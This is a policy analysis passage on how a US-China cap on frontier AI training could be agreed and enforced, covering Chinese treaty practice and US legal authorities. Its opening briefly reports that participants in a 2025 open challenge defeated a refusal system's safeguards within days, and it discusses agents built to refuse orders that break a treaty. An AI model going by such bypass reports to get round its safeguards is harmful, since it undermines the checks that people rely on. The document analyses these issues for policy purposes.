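*Treaty-Following AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty compliance into AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks without detailed instructions. A government's agents would follow its orders unless an order would break a particular treaty. If the treaty prohibited cyberattacks on power grids, for example, an agent would refuse to carry one out. Each government could then trust the other's agents without monitoring every order they received.

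The proposal depends on an agent that reliably interprets and obeys a treaty, and the main technical doubt is whether anyone can build one. Existing safeguards are not encouraging. Finke describes a 2025 open challenge to a system designed to refuse harmful requests, in which several people defeated the safeguards on all ten test cases within five days. They were outsiders typing requests, whereas a government could retrain its own agents or secretly use others that had never been trained to follow the treaty. Its rival would need a way to check which agents the government was using.

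Even a reliable version would do little to enforce a training cap at first. The proposal covers agents that governments use and leaves private companies' agents for later work. A company could still start a training run above 10^27 operations without involving a government's agent.

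## How China makes and keeps international commitments

A cap on AI training would need approval in Beijing as well as Washington. China has approved some agreements within weeks of signing them and left others unapproved for decades. The speed seems to depend more on what its leaders want than on legal procedure. How well China keeps its commitments is also only loosely related to their legal form.

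### Three levels of approval

China's 1990 law on concluding treaties sets out three levels of approval for binding agreements. The highest is ratification, which needs a decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 legislators that meets roughly every two months. The Standing Committee decides on peace treaties and other political treaties, agreements about borders, extradition or judicial assistance, and agreements that conflict with Chinese law. It also decides on any agreement that the parties say needs ratification.

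Other agreements may need only the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. The rest need neither ratification nor this approval. Officials file them with the State Council, or register them with the Foreign Ministry if a single ministry made the agreement in its own name. The law covers treaties, agreements and documents of the same nature, so it probably wouldn't cover a political commitment to cap AI training.

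The wording of a binding cap could affect which procedure China used. If the text made the cap subject to ratification, the Standing Committee would have to vote. If it required only that each government complete its own procedures, Article 10 of the law would let the two countries use different ones and bring the cap into force by exchanging diplomatic notes. China and the United States did something similar with a 2000 agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases, which entered into force less than nine months after signature. The United States treated it as an executive agreement, while Chinese law requires ratification for agreements of that kind. Negotiators might not be able to avoid a Standing Committee vote on an AI cap, however, because the law has a catch-all category for other treaties that need ratification, and China's main arms control treaties have gone to the committee.

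Communist Party leaders would make the real decision on a subject as important as AI. State Council rules that took effect in January 2023 require officials to report treaties involving vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). The rules mention politics, the economy and security, and an AI cap would affect all three. The law published in China Daily's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) keeps the formal roles much as they were in 1990, with the State Council concluding treaties and the legislature ratifying them. But the same law puts strategy and "top-level design" under a central foreign affairs body, according to NPC Observer's *China’s Foreign Relations Law* (2023), and that body is a Party commission led by Xi.

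In China the hardest approval comes before signature, whereas an American president signs a treaty and then seeks the votes of 67 senators. There is no well-known case of the Standing Committee rejecting a treaty that Party leaders supported. The 2023 rules also require government lawyers to review a text before China signs it, and China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022) notes that they set time limits for many of the steps ministries must take. The rules do not limit how long a signed treaty can wait for the legislature.

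China would need a decision by the Standing Committee to leave a ratified cap, just as it would to join one, whereas an American president can withdraw by letter. This requirement is a weak check because the leaders who wanted to withdraw would also control the vote.

### From signature to ratification

| Agreement | China signed | Legislature approved | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on a new mediation organisation | 30 May 2025 | June 2025 | 1 |
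| Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong | 19 Dec 1984 | 10 April 1985 | 4 |
| Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | 3 Sept 2016 | 4 |
| Protocol on mines and booby traps | 14 Sept 1981 | 8 March 1982 | 6 |
| Agreement on biodiversity in the high seas | 20 Sept 2023 | 28 Oct 2025 | 25 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 Jan 1993 | 30 Dec 1996 | 48 |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | 10 Dec 1982 | 15 May 1996 | 161 |
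| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 Sept 1996 | Not yet | – |

The dates for the mines protocol come from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' table of conventions China has joined, *中国参加国际公约情况一览表(1875-2003)* (2003), and those for the high seas agreement come from China Daily. These eight agreements are not a random sample, so the range is more informative than an average. China ratified the mediation convention in four weeks, but that convention created an organisation that Beijing had proposed and that is based in Hong Kong. The law of the sea convention did not enter into force until 1994, so China had little reason to hurry.

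Approval by the State Council instead of the legislature isn't always fast. In January 2010, the State Council accepted two amendments to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, according to a Foreign Ministry list for that year. Governments had adopted the amendments in 1997 and 1999.

China can also approve an agreement before signing it. In August 2000 the Standing Committee authorised the government to finish negotiating China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) and left ratification to the president. China signed in Doha on 11 November 2001, submitted its ratification the same day and became a member a month later. Party leaders could prepare for an AI cap in the same way, so that China would be ready to be bound as soon as the United States was.

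China may also time its ratifications to match American ones. Both countries delivered their ratifications of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, one day after the US Senate consented and nearly four months after China's Standing Committee had approved ratification. The timing could be partly coincidence, since the convention was about to enter into force and both countries wanted to join before it did. But they planned to join the Paris Agreement together.

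### Joining Paris on the same day

The Standing Committee ratified the Paris Agreement on the morning of 3 September 2016, according to Sixth Tone's *China Ratifies Paris Climate Change Agreement*. That afternoon in Hangzhou, Xi and Obama each gave the UN secretary-general their country's document for joining the agreement, according to *Xi Jinping, President Barack Obama of US and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon* (2016), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Obama used executive authority and so did not need a vote in Congress, according to EESI, an environmental policy group in Washington.

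The US executive act and the Chinese legislative vote therefore produced the same legal result within hours, a little over four months after both countries signed the Paris Agreement in April. They had also prepared for it with political commitments. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) lists a meeting at Sunnylands in 2013, a joint announcement in 2014, and joint presidential statements in September 2015 and March 2016. This supports the idea that political commitments can lead to binding ones. But a training cap would demand much more of both countries than the Paris Agreement, under which each chose its own emissions target and faced no penalty for missing it.

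Trump announced the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 1 June 2017. Shortly before the announcement, Premier Li Keqiang said in Berlin that China would "stick to the commitment for sure", and a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said it would do so "no matter what stances others take" (China Daily's *Beijing sticks with accord on warming* (2017)). A Hoover Institution survey of official statements found the same message from other Chinese sources. China has stayed in the agreement, although its self-set targets let its emissions keep growing for years.

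Beijing was less polite when President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement. Vice-Premier Han Zheng welcomed the return but said he expected the United States to "uphold the agreement", the South China Morning Post reported. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said that the United States had chosen to "come and go as it likes", and compared it to a truant returning to class. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on April 16, 2021* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) records his complaint that by the end of 2019 American emissions were 12% below their 2005 level, less than half of the 26 to 28% cut that Obama had promised by 2025. Zhao also said that the United States had failed to submit required reports for three years and owed money to a climate fund, but he did not complain that Obama had bypassed the Senate.

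Trump left the Paris Agreement again in his second term. On 7 January 2026 he also ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UN climate convention, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The Senate had consented to that convention in 1992. So on climate policy alone, Chinese officials have seen one president abandon an executive agreement twice and then order the country out of a treaty the Senate had approved. China's Foreign Ministry called the decision to leave the 66 bodies "nothing new" (CGTN (2026)).

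China benefits from this contrast and so has a reason to emphasise it. But its officials would still have good reason to doubt that a Senate vote would keep the United States in an AI agreement.

### China's binding promises

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the most encouraging part of China's record for an AI deal, because it gives foreign inspectors access to industry. China declared its former chemical weapons production sites and has admitted international inspectors several hundred times, often to commercial chemical plants. In recent years the US State Department has said it cannot certify China's compliance because of Chinese research on drugs and toxins that could have military uses. China denies having a chemical weapons programme, and it long criticised the United States for being slow to destroy its stockpile. The United States finished in July 2023, 11 years after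 its final deadline.

China's record on the law of the sea is much worse. In July 2016 an arbitral tribunal in The Hague ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. The Philippines had brought the case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which makes such rulings binding. China refused to take part in the case and calls the ruling "null and void". Its coast guard has continued to obstruct Philippine vessels in the area.

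Beijing argues that it broke no promise by rejecting the 2016 South China Sea ruling, because the tribunal had no jurisdiction. In its view, the dispute was about who owned islands and reefs, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not decide. China had also used its right under the convention, in 2006, to opt out of arbitration about maritime boundaries. The tribunal rejected most of these objections and decided that it could hear most of the case. The convention left that decision to the tribunal, so China's position is hard to defend legally, but China is disputing how the convention applies rather than dismissing treaties in general.

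China makes a similar argument about Hong Kong. In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, it promised the territory a high degree of autonomy and an unchanged way of life for 50 years after the 1997 handover. China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020 and changed its election rules in 2021. Britain then said China was in continuing breach of the declaration. The Chinese government answers that its policies for Hong Kong were its own statement of intent, not a promise to Britain, and that Britain has had no right to supervise the territory since 1997. In 2017 a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance. But both governments agreed in the text to implement all of it, and they registered it with the United Nations as a treaty.

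In both disputes China remained a party to the treaty but denied having made the promise the other side claimed, and rejected any outside ruling on the matter. It is similarly careful with organisations it supports. When it ratified the convention on the mediation body in Hong Kong, it declared that it would not submit its WTO disputes there (IOMed 2025). China has accepted outside judges in trade, however. After it lost a WTO case over its rare earth export limits in 2014, it ended the quotas within months. It is still unlikely to let an international court decide whether a Chinese training run broke the cap, so the agreement would need precise definitions and a joint commission that could see the relevant data.

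The most relevant recent agreement between China and the United States is the "Phase One" trade deal, signed on 15 January 2020. It entered into force 30 days later without a vote in either legislature. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought only about 57% of the total it had committed to. The Chinese government says that it carried out the agreement in good faith despite the pandemic and disrupted supply chains, and that the United States broke its own obligations by adding new restrictions on Chinese companies. The pandemic did reduce some purchases, especially of travel services, but China was already behind schedule on goods that the pandemic affected less.

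This is a good precedent for reaching a deal quickly, but compliance was poor. A cap on AI training might be easier to keep than a promise to buy goods, because a government can forbid a training run more easily than it can create demand for American aircraft.

### The test ban and political promises

China has not announced a nuclear test since July 1996, although it never ratified the test-ban treaty it signed that September. It denies the American accusation that it carried out a very small test in 2020. The government says it supports the treaty and has sent it to the legislature for review. Since the Party could have arranged a vote at any time in the past 25 years, Beijing is probably waiting for the United States to ratify first. China could also sign an AI treaty and leave it unratified if the US Senate did not act.

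China's political promises on missile exports became more reliable as they became more exact. In 1991 China told the United States that it would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that restricts sales of missiles able to carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. Two years later the United States imposed sanctions because it believed that China had sent M-11 missile parts to Pakistan. China denied breaking its promise and argued that the M-11 fell outside the guidelines. It said the sanctions forced it to reconsider the commitment, and accused the United States of breaking its own 1982 promise to reduce arms sales to Taiwan.

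Part of the argument was technical, because a missile designed to carry a heavy warhead a short distance can carry a lighter one farther. The two governments settled that question in October 1994 by agreeing to judge missiles by their inherent capability. China promised wider restrictions in 2000 and published export rules in 2002. It seems largely to have stopped selling complete missiles of this kind after the mid-1990s, but the United States continued to penalise Chinese companies for selling missile parts and technology. Beijing objected and said it enforced its own rules. An AI cap could produce a similar argument about whether further training of a finished model counts towards the limit, and it would be better to settle this before signing.

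The 2015 understanding on cyber-espionage succeeded for a shorter time. Xi and Obama said that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to help its companies. By mid-2016 the security firm FireEye had found that successful intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in 2014, a year before the understanding. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, American criminal charges against Chinese officers and the threat of sanctions had all contributed.

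In late 2018 American officials said that China was breaking the promise, and the Justice Department charged two men it linked to Chinese intelligence with a long hacking campaign against technology companies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the charges fabricated, said China had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets, and accused the United States of spying on a vast scale. Outsiders cannot fully settle this dispute, because the understanding had no inspections and hackers try to hide who they work for. The evidence suggests that American pressure changed Chinese behaviour for a time, and that the promise alone did little to sustain the change.

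China also uses official dialogues as leverage. In August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled or suspended eight channels with the United States, including military talks and cooperation on climate change. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Both times, Beijing said the United States had damaged the conditions for cooperation. A similar dispute could stop the AI dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026, perhaps when they would be most useful.

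### Whether Beijing cares about legal form

Chinese officials often ask for binding law, but they also expect other governments to keep political promises. Since 2008 China and Russia have proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States opposes the draft, partly because it has no system for verification, and has generally preferred voluntary rules. In 2024 China suggested that the five recognised nuclear powers promise, in either a treaty or a political statement, never to use nuclear weapons first against one another. Its willingness to accept either form on such an important subject suggests that legal form is not decisive for Beijing.

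Beijing treats the three US-Chinese communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982 as the foundation of the relationship and accuses the United States of violating them when it sells arms to Taiwan. The Reagan administration told Congress that the 1982 communiqué was a statement of future policy and not an agreement with legal force. American negotiators who chose a political commitment for AI because it was easy to leave might therefore find that China regarded it as a serious obligation. They should state clearly in the text how either side may withdraw.

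Chinese complaints about American reliability mostly concern changes of policy. Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has argued that a great power's leadership depends on its "strategic credibility", and that Trump's withdrawals during his first term damaged America's credibility. His criticism is about conduct, and it applies to treaties and political commitments alike. A statute that stayed in force after the agreement ended, as Hathaway suggests, would address the Chinese complaint more directly than a Senate vote.

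Chinese proposals on AI have concentrated on international institutions. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported discussions at the United Nations about a body to govern AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Neither proposal included a limit on how powerful a model could be. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but the ban would not have covered developing them. A training cap would restrict development, so it would require a change in Chinese policy whatever its legal form.

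The R Street Institute complains that China sent Foreign Ministry diplomats instead of technical experts to its AI talks with the Biden administration, which limited what the two sides could discuss. This may have been a sign of low interest, but it may also reflect Chinese procedure, since the 1990 law gives the Foreign Ministry a role in preparing most agreements between governments. The law also lets other ministries draft the Chinese text with the Foreign Ministry, so more technical officials in the delegation would be a sign that Beijing was considering actual limits.

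### What China could match fastest

| American form | Likely Chinese procedure | A fast Chinese precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Decision by Party leaders | 2015 cyber understanding, announced at a summit |
| Sole executive agreement | State Council approval or filing, unless the subject needs ratification | Phase One trade deal, in force 30 days after signature |
| Congressional-executive agreement or Senate-ratified treaty | Standing Committee ratification, if the text calls for it | Mediation convention, ratified in four weeks; WTO entry, approved in advance |

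China could make a political commitment fastest, because Xi could announce one at a summit as soon as Party leaders had agreed. Among the binding forms, an executive agreement would probably be quickest, especially if the text let each country follow its own approval procedure. But China's approval of a Senate-ratified treaty might take only a few weeks longer, or no longer if the Standing Committee approved it beforehand.

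The United States therefore has little reason to choose a weaker form of agreement to suit Chinese procedure. If China wanted a cap, it could probably be ready before Congress was. It might still delay ratification until the United States was ready. If the Senate never voted, China could leave the AI treaty signed but unratified, as it has done with the nuclear test ban.

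## Whether a deal could bind private AI developers without new legislation

In the United States, it would mostly be private companies that had to comply with the cap agreed with China. An international agreement binds the United States as a state, but it does not by itself make it illegal for a developer in Texas to start a training run of 2 × 10^27 operations. If the developer went ahead, the United States would have broken its promise to China even though the developer might not have broken any law.

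The clearest case is a political commitment, which could not bind private AI developers without new legislation because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, non-binding instruments do not change existing legal requirements. A binding agreement could do so only if it were self-executing or if Congress had already given the president the relevant power.

### Medellín v. Texas

The leading case on self-execution concerned José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. A ratified treaty required the police to tell him that he could contact his consulate, and they had not done so. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to reconsider his conviction and those of about 50 other Mexicans. In a memorandum, President George W. Bush then told state courts to comply.

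In 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Texas, by six votes to three according to a Federalist Society summary. It accepted that the United States had an international obligation to obey the ruling, but held that the treaties behind it were not self-executing. Under the UN Charter, for example, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The justices read this as a promise of future action by governments, not as an instruction to judges. The majority also held that Bush's memorandum could not make the obligation domestic law, because turning such a treaty into domestic law is up to Congress. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its obligations.

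The imagined cap, under which neither government will let anyone on its territory exceed the limit, looks much like the promise in the UN Charter. Negotiators could instead write "no person may train", and the Senate could consent on the understanding that courts may apply the rule directly. A judge might then be able to stop a training run without a further statute. But the Senate has often declared treaties, especially human rights treaties, non-self-executing, meaning that courts may not apply them directly. Lawyers also generally accept that a treaty cannot create a crime or spend public money without an act of Congress. So even a self-executing treaty would probably leave the government with lawsuits as its only means of enforcement, and the treaty would first need 67 votes in the Senate. A congressional-executive agreement avoids the problem if Congress approves the deal and its implementing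 law in one vote.

### Presidential orders

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* less than eight weeks later. Courts still use the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

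An order requiring AI companies to obey a cap would start in the uncertain category. It would move towards the weakest one if Congress had considered a training limit and voted it down. Truman's legal position was weakened in this way because Congress had in 1947 rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. A president who planned to act alone might therefore prefer that Congress not vote on an AI bill.

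Executive agreements have sometimes changed private rights without a statute. In January 1981 the United States and Iran ended the hostage crisis with a deal that moved American companies' claims against Iran out of US courts and into a new tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, challenged the deal, but the Supreme Court upheld it, partly because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle such claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court held that a presidential agreement with Germany overrode a California law. The law made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Nazi era, while the agreement dealt with claims over such policies through a German foundation.

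An AI agreement might similarly override a state law that interfered with it. But neither case created a new duty for a company to stop making something. The Supreme Court has also since treated the first case as very narrow, most recently in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the February decision that ended President Trump's emergency tariffs.

### Five existing powers

Without a new law, the president would have to use statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The table shows how those statutes would apply to an American company that plans a run above 10^27 operations on its own chips in the United States.

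| Power | Require reports? | Delay the run? | Forbid the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Only about exports and sites abroad | Not directly | No, but could forbid runs abroad that need American chips |
| Emergency economic powers | Only where there is a foreign interest | Possibly, during an investigation | Doubtful |
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Possibly, by putting defence orders first | Probably not |
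| Terms in government contracts | Yes, if the company accepts them | Yes, if the company accepts them | Yes, if the company accepts them |
| Supply-chain designation | No | No | No |

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of chips and other technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run it. The Trump administration announced that May that it would withdraw the rule. The rule would have restricted companies from sending powerful models abroad, but they could still have trained them in the United States.

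Export controls would be more useful for stopping developers from avoiding the cap by training abroad. A developer could try to move a large training run to a data centre in the Persian Gulf, but the chips there would probably have needed an American licence. The Commerce Department could make future licences conditional on reports about large runs and a promise not to exceed the cap. It could do so quickly, and a court challenge would be difficult because the 2018 act exempts these decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. A developer could still argue that the department had exceeded its authority under the statute. If the rule covered published weights, the developer could also argue that it restricted speech, an argument some judges accepted about encryption software in the 1990s.

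### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate or prohibit a wide range of transactions. Presidents mostly use it for sanctions. Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs, but the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that it does not authorise tariffs.

The majority pointed out that the act's long list of powers does not include taxing imports. That reasoning is less of a problem for an AI cap than it was for the tariffs, because the list does include "prohibit". The act also lets the president "block" a transaction during an investigation, which might be enough to delay a training run for some months.

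The more serious obstacle is that IEEPA covers only property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". A training run by an American company on its own chips in Texas doesn't obviously qualify. Government lawyers could point to foreign shareholders, lenders or customers, and in sanctions cases the Treasury Department defines an interest very broadly. But almost every large American company has some foreign shareholders, so this argument would give the president power over most of the economy. IEEPA also requires a threat that comes mainly from outside the United States. Chinese AI might meet that test, but it would be odd to answer a Chinese threat by restraining an American company.

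Three of the six justices in the tariff majority, including Chief Justice John Roberts, also wanted clear authorisation from Congress before a president used a power of such economic importance, even in an emergency involving foreign affairs. The other three reached the same result by an ordinary reading of the statute. A developer challenging a cap could hope for votes from both groups.

Even if the president lost such a case, the cap might stay in effect while the courts decided. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their rulings, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That took about a year, compared with less than eight weeks for the steel mills. But Beijing would have little reason to restrain its companies in exchange for an order that American judges seemed likely to strike down.

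IEEPA better fits the part of a deal that covers foreign use of American cloud computing. Because a Chinese customer is a foreign national, the president could require American cloud companies to report when such a customer starts a large training run on their machines, or forbid them to provide the service.

### The Defense Production Act

President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to impose the only federal reporting rule so far based on the size of a training run. His executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their plans for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the results of safety tests, and any very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

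The legal basis was section 705, which lets the president require reports and inspect premises to administer the act or to study the industries that defence depends on. A developer could object that Congress had factories and raw materials in mind, but the armed forces use frontier models, and a demand for information is much easier to defend than a ban. A president acting without Congress could therefore impose the reporting duty more safely than any other part of the hypothetical deal.

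Section 705 has two drawbacks for an international deal. First, it protects information that a company asks the government to keep confidential, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. A president would have to make that finding before passing a developer's training plans to China. Second, Congress enacts most of the statute, including this section, for limited periods. The 2018 renewal ran only to 30 September 2025, so a five-year reporting duty would depend on further extensions.

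The act also lets the government put its defence contracts ahead of a company's other work, so a large Pentagon order for computing time might delay a training run. But to ration chips in the civilian market, the president would have to find that they were scarce and essential to defence. An order that kept chips idle to honour a deal with China would look like a misuse of a law meant to increase production. The act was already in force in 1952, when the government admitted in *Youngstown* that it had not met the act's conditions for seizing property.

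### Promises by the developers

The president could also ask the companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of oversight for frontier models: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes it as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

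A similar document could contain a training cap, and the companies could sign it within days of a summit. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce may violate antitrust law, and a president's signature does not excuse them. One possible solution is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a provision Congress made permanent. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Such an agreement can last five years, the same length as the imagined cap. However, officials would have to show that it served national defence, and any company that declined to join could carry on training.

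Government contracts would add some pressure, because an agency could buy only from developers that reported their large training runs and stayed below the cap. The president has wide authority over purchasing but must use it to promote economy and efficiency, and courts blocked President Biden's attempt to use it to require vaccination among contractors' employees. A rule about models that a supplier trains for other customers could fail for the same reason, and a company could also avoid the rule by giving up the contract.

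### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic took that risk in 2026 when it refused to relax contract terms restricting the Pentagon's use of its Claude models, because it was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

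Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws that had only one publicly reported use between them, according to Lawfare. Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court, with opposite results. In California, a judge called the government's record "slim" and found in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United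 States Department of War*).

The appeals ruling shows that judges may defer heavily to the Pentagon on what it buys. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the industry association CCIA complained that the decision widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position. The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), so Anthropic stayed excluded while it argued its case.

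The designation did not extend far beyond military work, though. In the California case, the Justice Department conceded that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's note *ICYMI*. Nothing in either case stopped Anthropic from training models, and it kept doing so throughout the year.

This makes designation a poor way to enforce a cap. Katsas's reasoning depended on the fear that a supplier would interfere with a product the Pentagon was using, and a developer that trained too large a model would not create that risk. If officials designated it anyway to punish it for opposing the deal with China, they could expect a court to find retaliation, as in California. The power can also work against restraint, since the Pentagon used it on a company that wanted stricter limits on its own technology than the government did.

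### What a cap on single runs would miss

Even if it could be enforced perfectly, the hypothetical cap would block only individual runs above 10^27 operations. A developer could still do any number of smaller experiments and use the results to build better models within the limit.

Negotiators could lower the cap on single training runs, as MIRI's draft does, but it would then cover many more developers. Or they could limit the total computing power that a company uses for AI research, including experiments before the final run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers this kind of cap to rules that depend on judging how dangerous each model is. A cap on total computing power would require far more detailed reports than a cap on single runs. The American government could probably obtain those reports under Section 705, but China could not.

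### Chinese control over companies

Beijing would also need new rules, but it would depend on them much less. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and many must first pass a security assessment. Officials have registered hundreds of services. However, the rules exempt models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could train a model of any size for internal use without registering it, and that kind of training run would worry Washington.

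Other permits affect training more directly. Commercial data centres need a telecommunications licence, large ones also go through an energy review, and local governments control the land. Officials could often stop a very large training run by refusing power or permission to expand.

Party and state officials can also act without a published rule. In November 2020 regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months. State investors hold small stakes with special rights in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese AI developers, and large private companies have Party committees. A Chinese company ordered to cancel a training run would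 be very unlikely to sue.

A Chinese developer might still quietly disobey an order from Beijing. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and the country's measured share of the computing power behind Bitcoin fell to zero that summer. By January 2022, Cambridge University researchers put it back at about a fifth of the world total, apparently because miners were operating in secret. Mining is much easier to split between small sites than AI training is, and Beijing would probably watch a few frontier developers more closely than thousands of miners. But the episode is a reason not to assume that the Party can shut down any computer it chooses in China.

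Informal control is also hard for the United States to verify. A telephone call from a Party official leaves no public record, and a second call can reverse it. American negotiators could ask China to publish a regulation that uses the agreement's threshold, names an agency and sets penalties for developers. The regulation would not prove compliance, but it would be more embarrassing for Chinese officials to abandon than an informal instruction.

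### What a new American law would add

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the most detailed recent outline of such a law. It proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model. The government could block a release or a training run that presented an unacceptable risk to the public, but it would have to follow a defined procedure to avoid arbitrary decisions.

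No existing statute clearly gives the president the power to block training on the basis of risk. Even if Congress granted that power, it would not be enough to enforce a hypothetical cap of 10^27 operations. A developer could exceed the cap and argue that its model was safe, and an agency that disagreed would have to prove its case. Congress would also need to make breaking an internationally agreed limit sufficient grounds for stopping a training run.

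Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and considers it helpful but too short. Lifland believes that making AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. For that reason, Lifland thinks it would probably require an international deal. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

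Senator Sanders, who has also called for a treaty, announced a much stricter bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A permanent ban in American law would outlast any agreement with China. However, it is hard to know before a training run begins whether it will produce a superintelligence, so the department would need a measurable limit to enforce, such as a cap on training operations.

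Neither plan has obvious momentum. When Amodei first asked in June for a government power to block dangerous AI, his request went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November version was received coolly outside Anthropic. Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further and companies liable for harm they cause, a position Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Developers that want one national rule may resist both provisions.

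A deal with inspections would need still more from Congress. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets foreign inspectors into private American plants. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. That law set criminal penalties, protected trade secrets and provided for search warrants when a company refused entry. Inspections of American commercial plants began only in 2000. A similar delay before Chinese inspectors could enter American data centres would take up more than half the term of a five-year cap.
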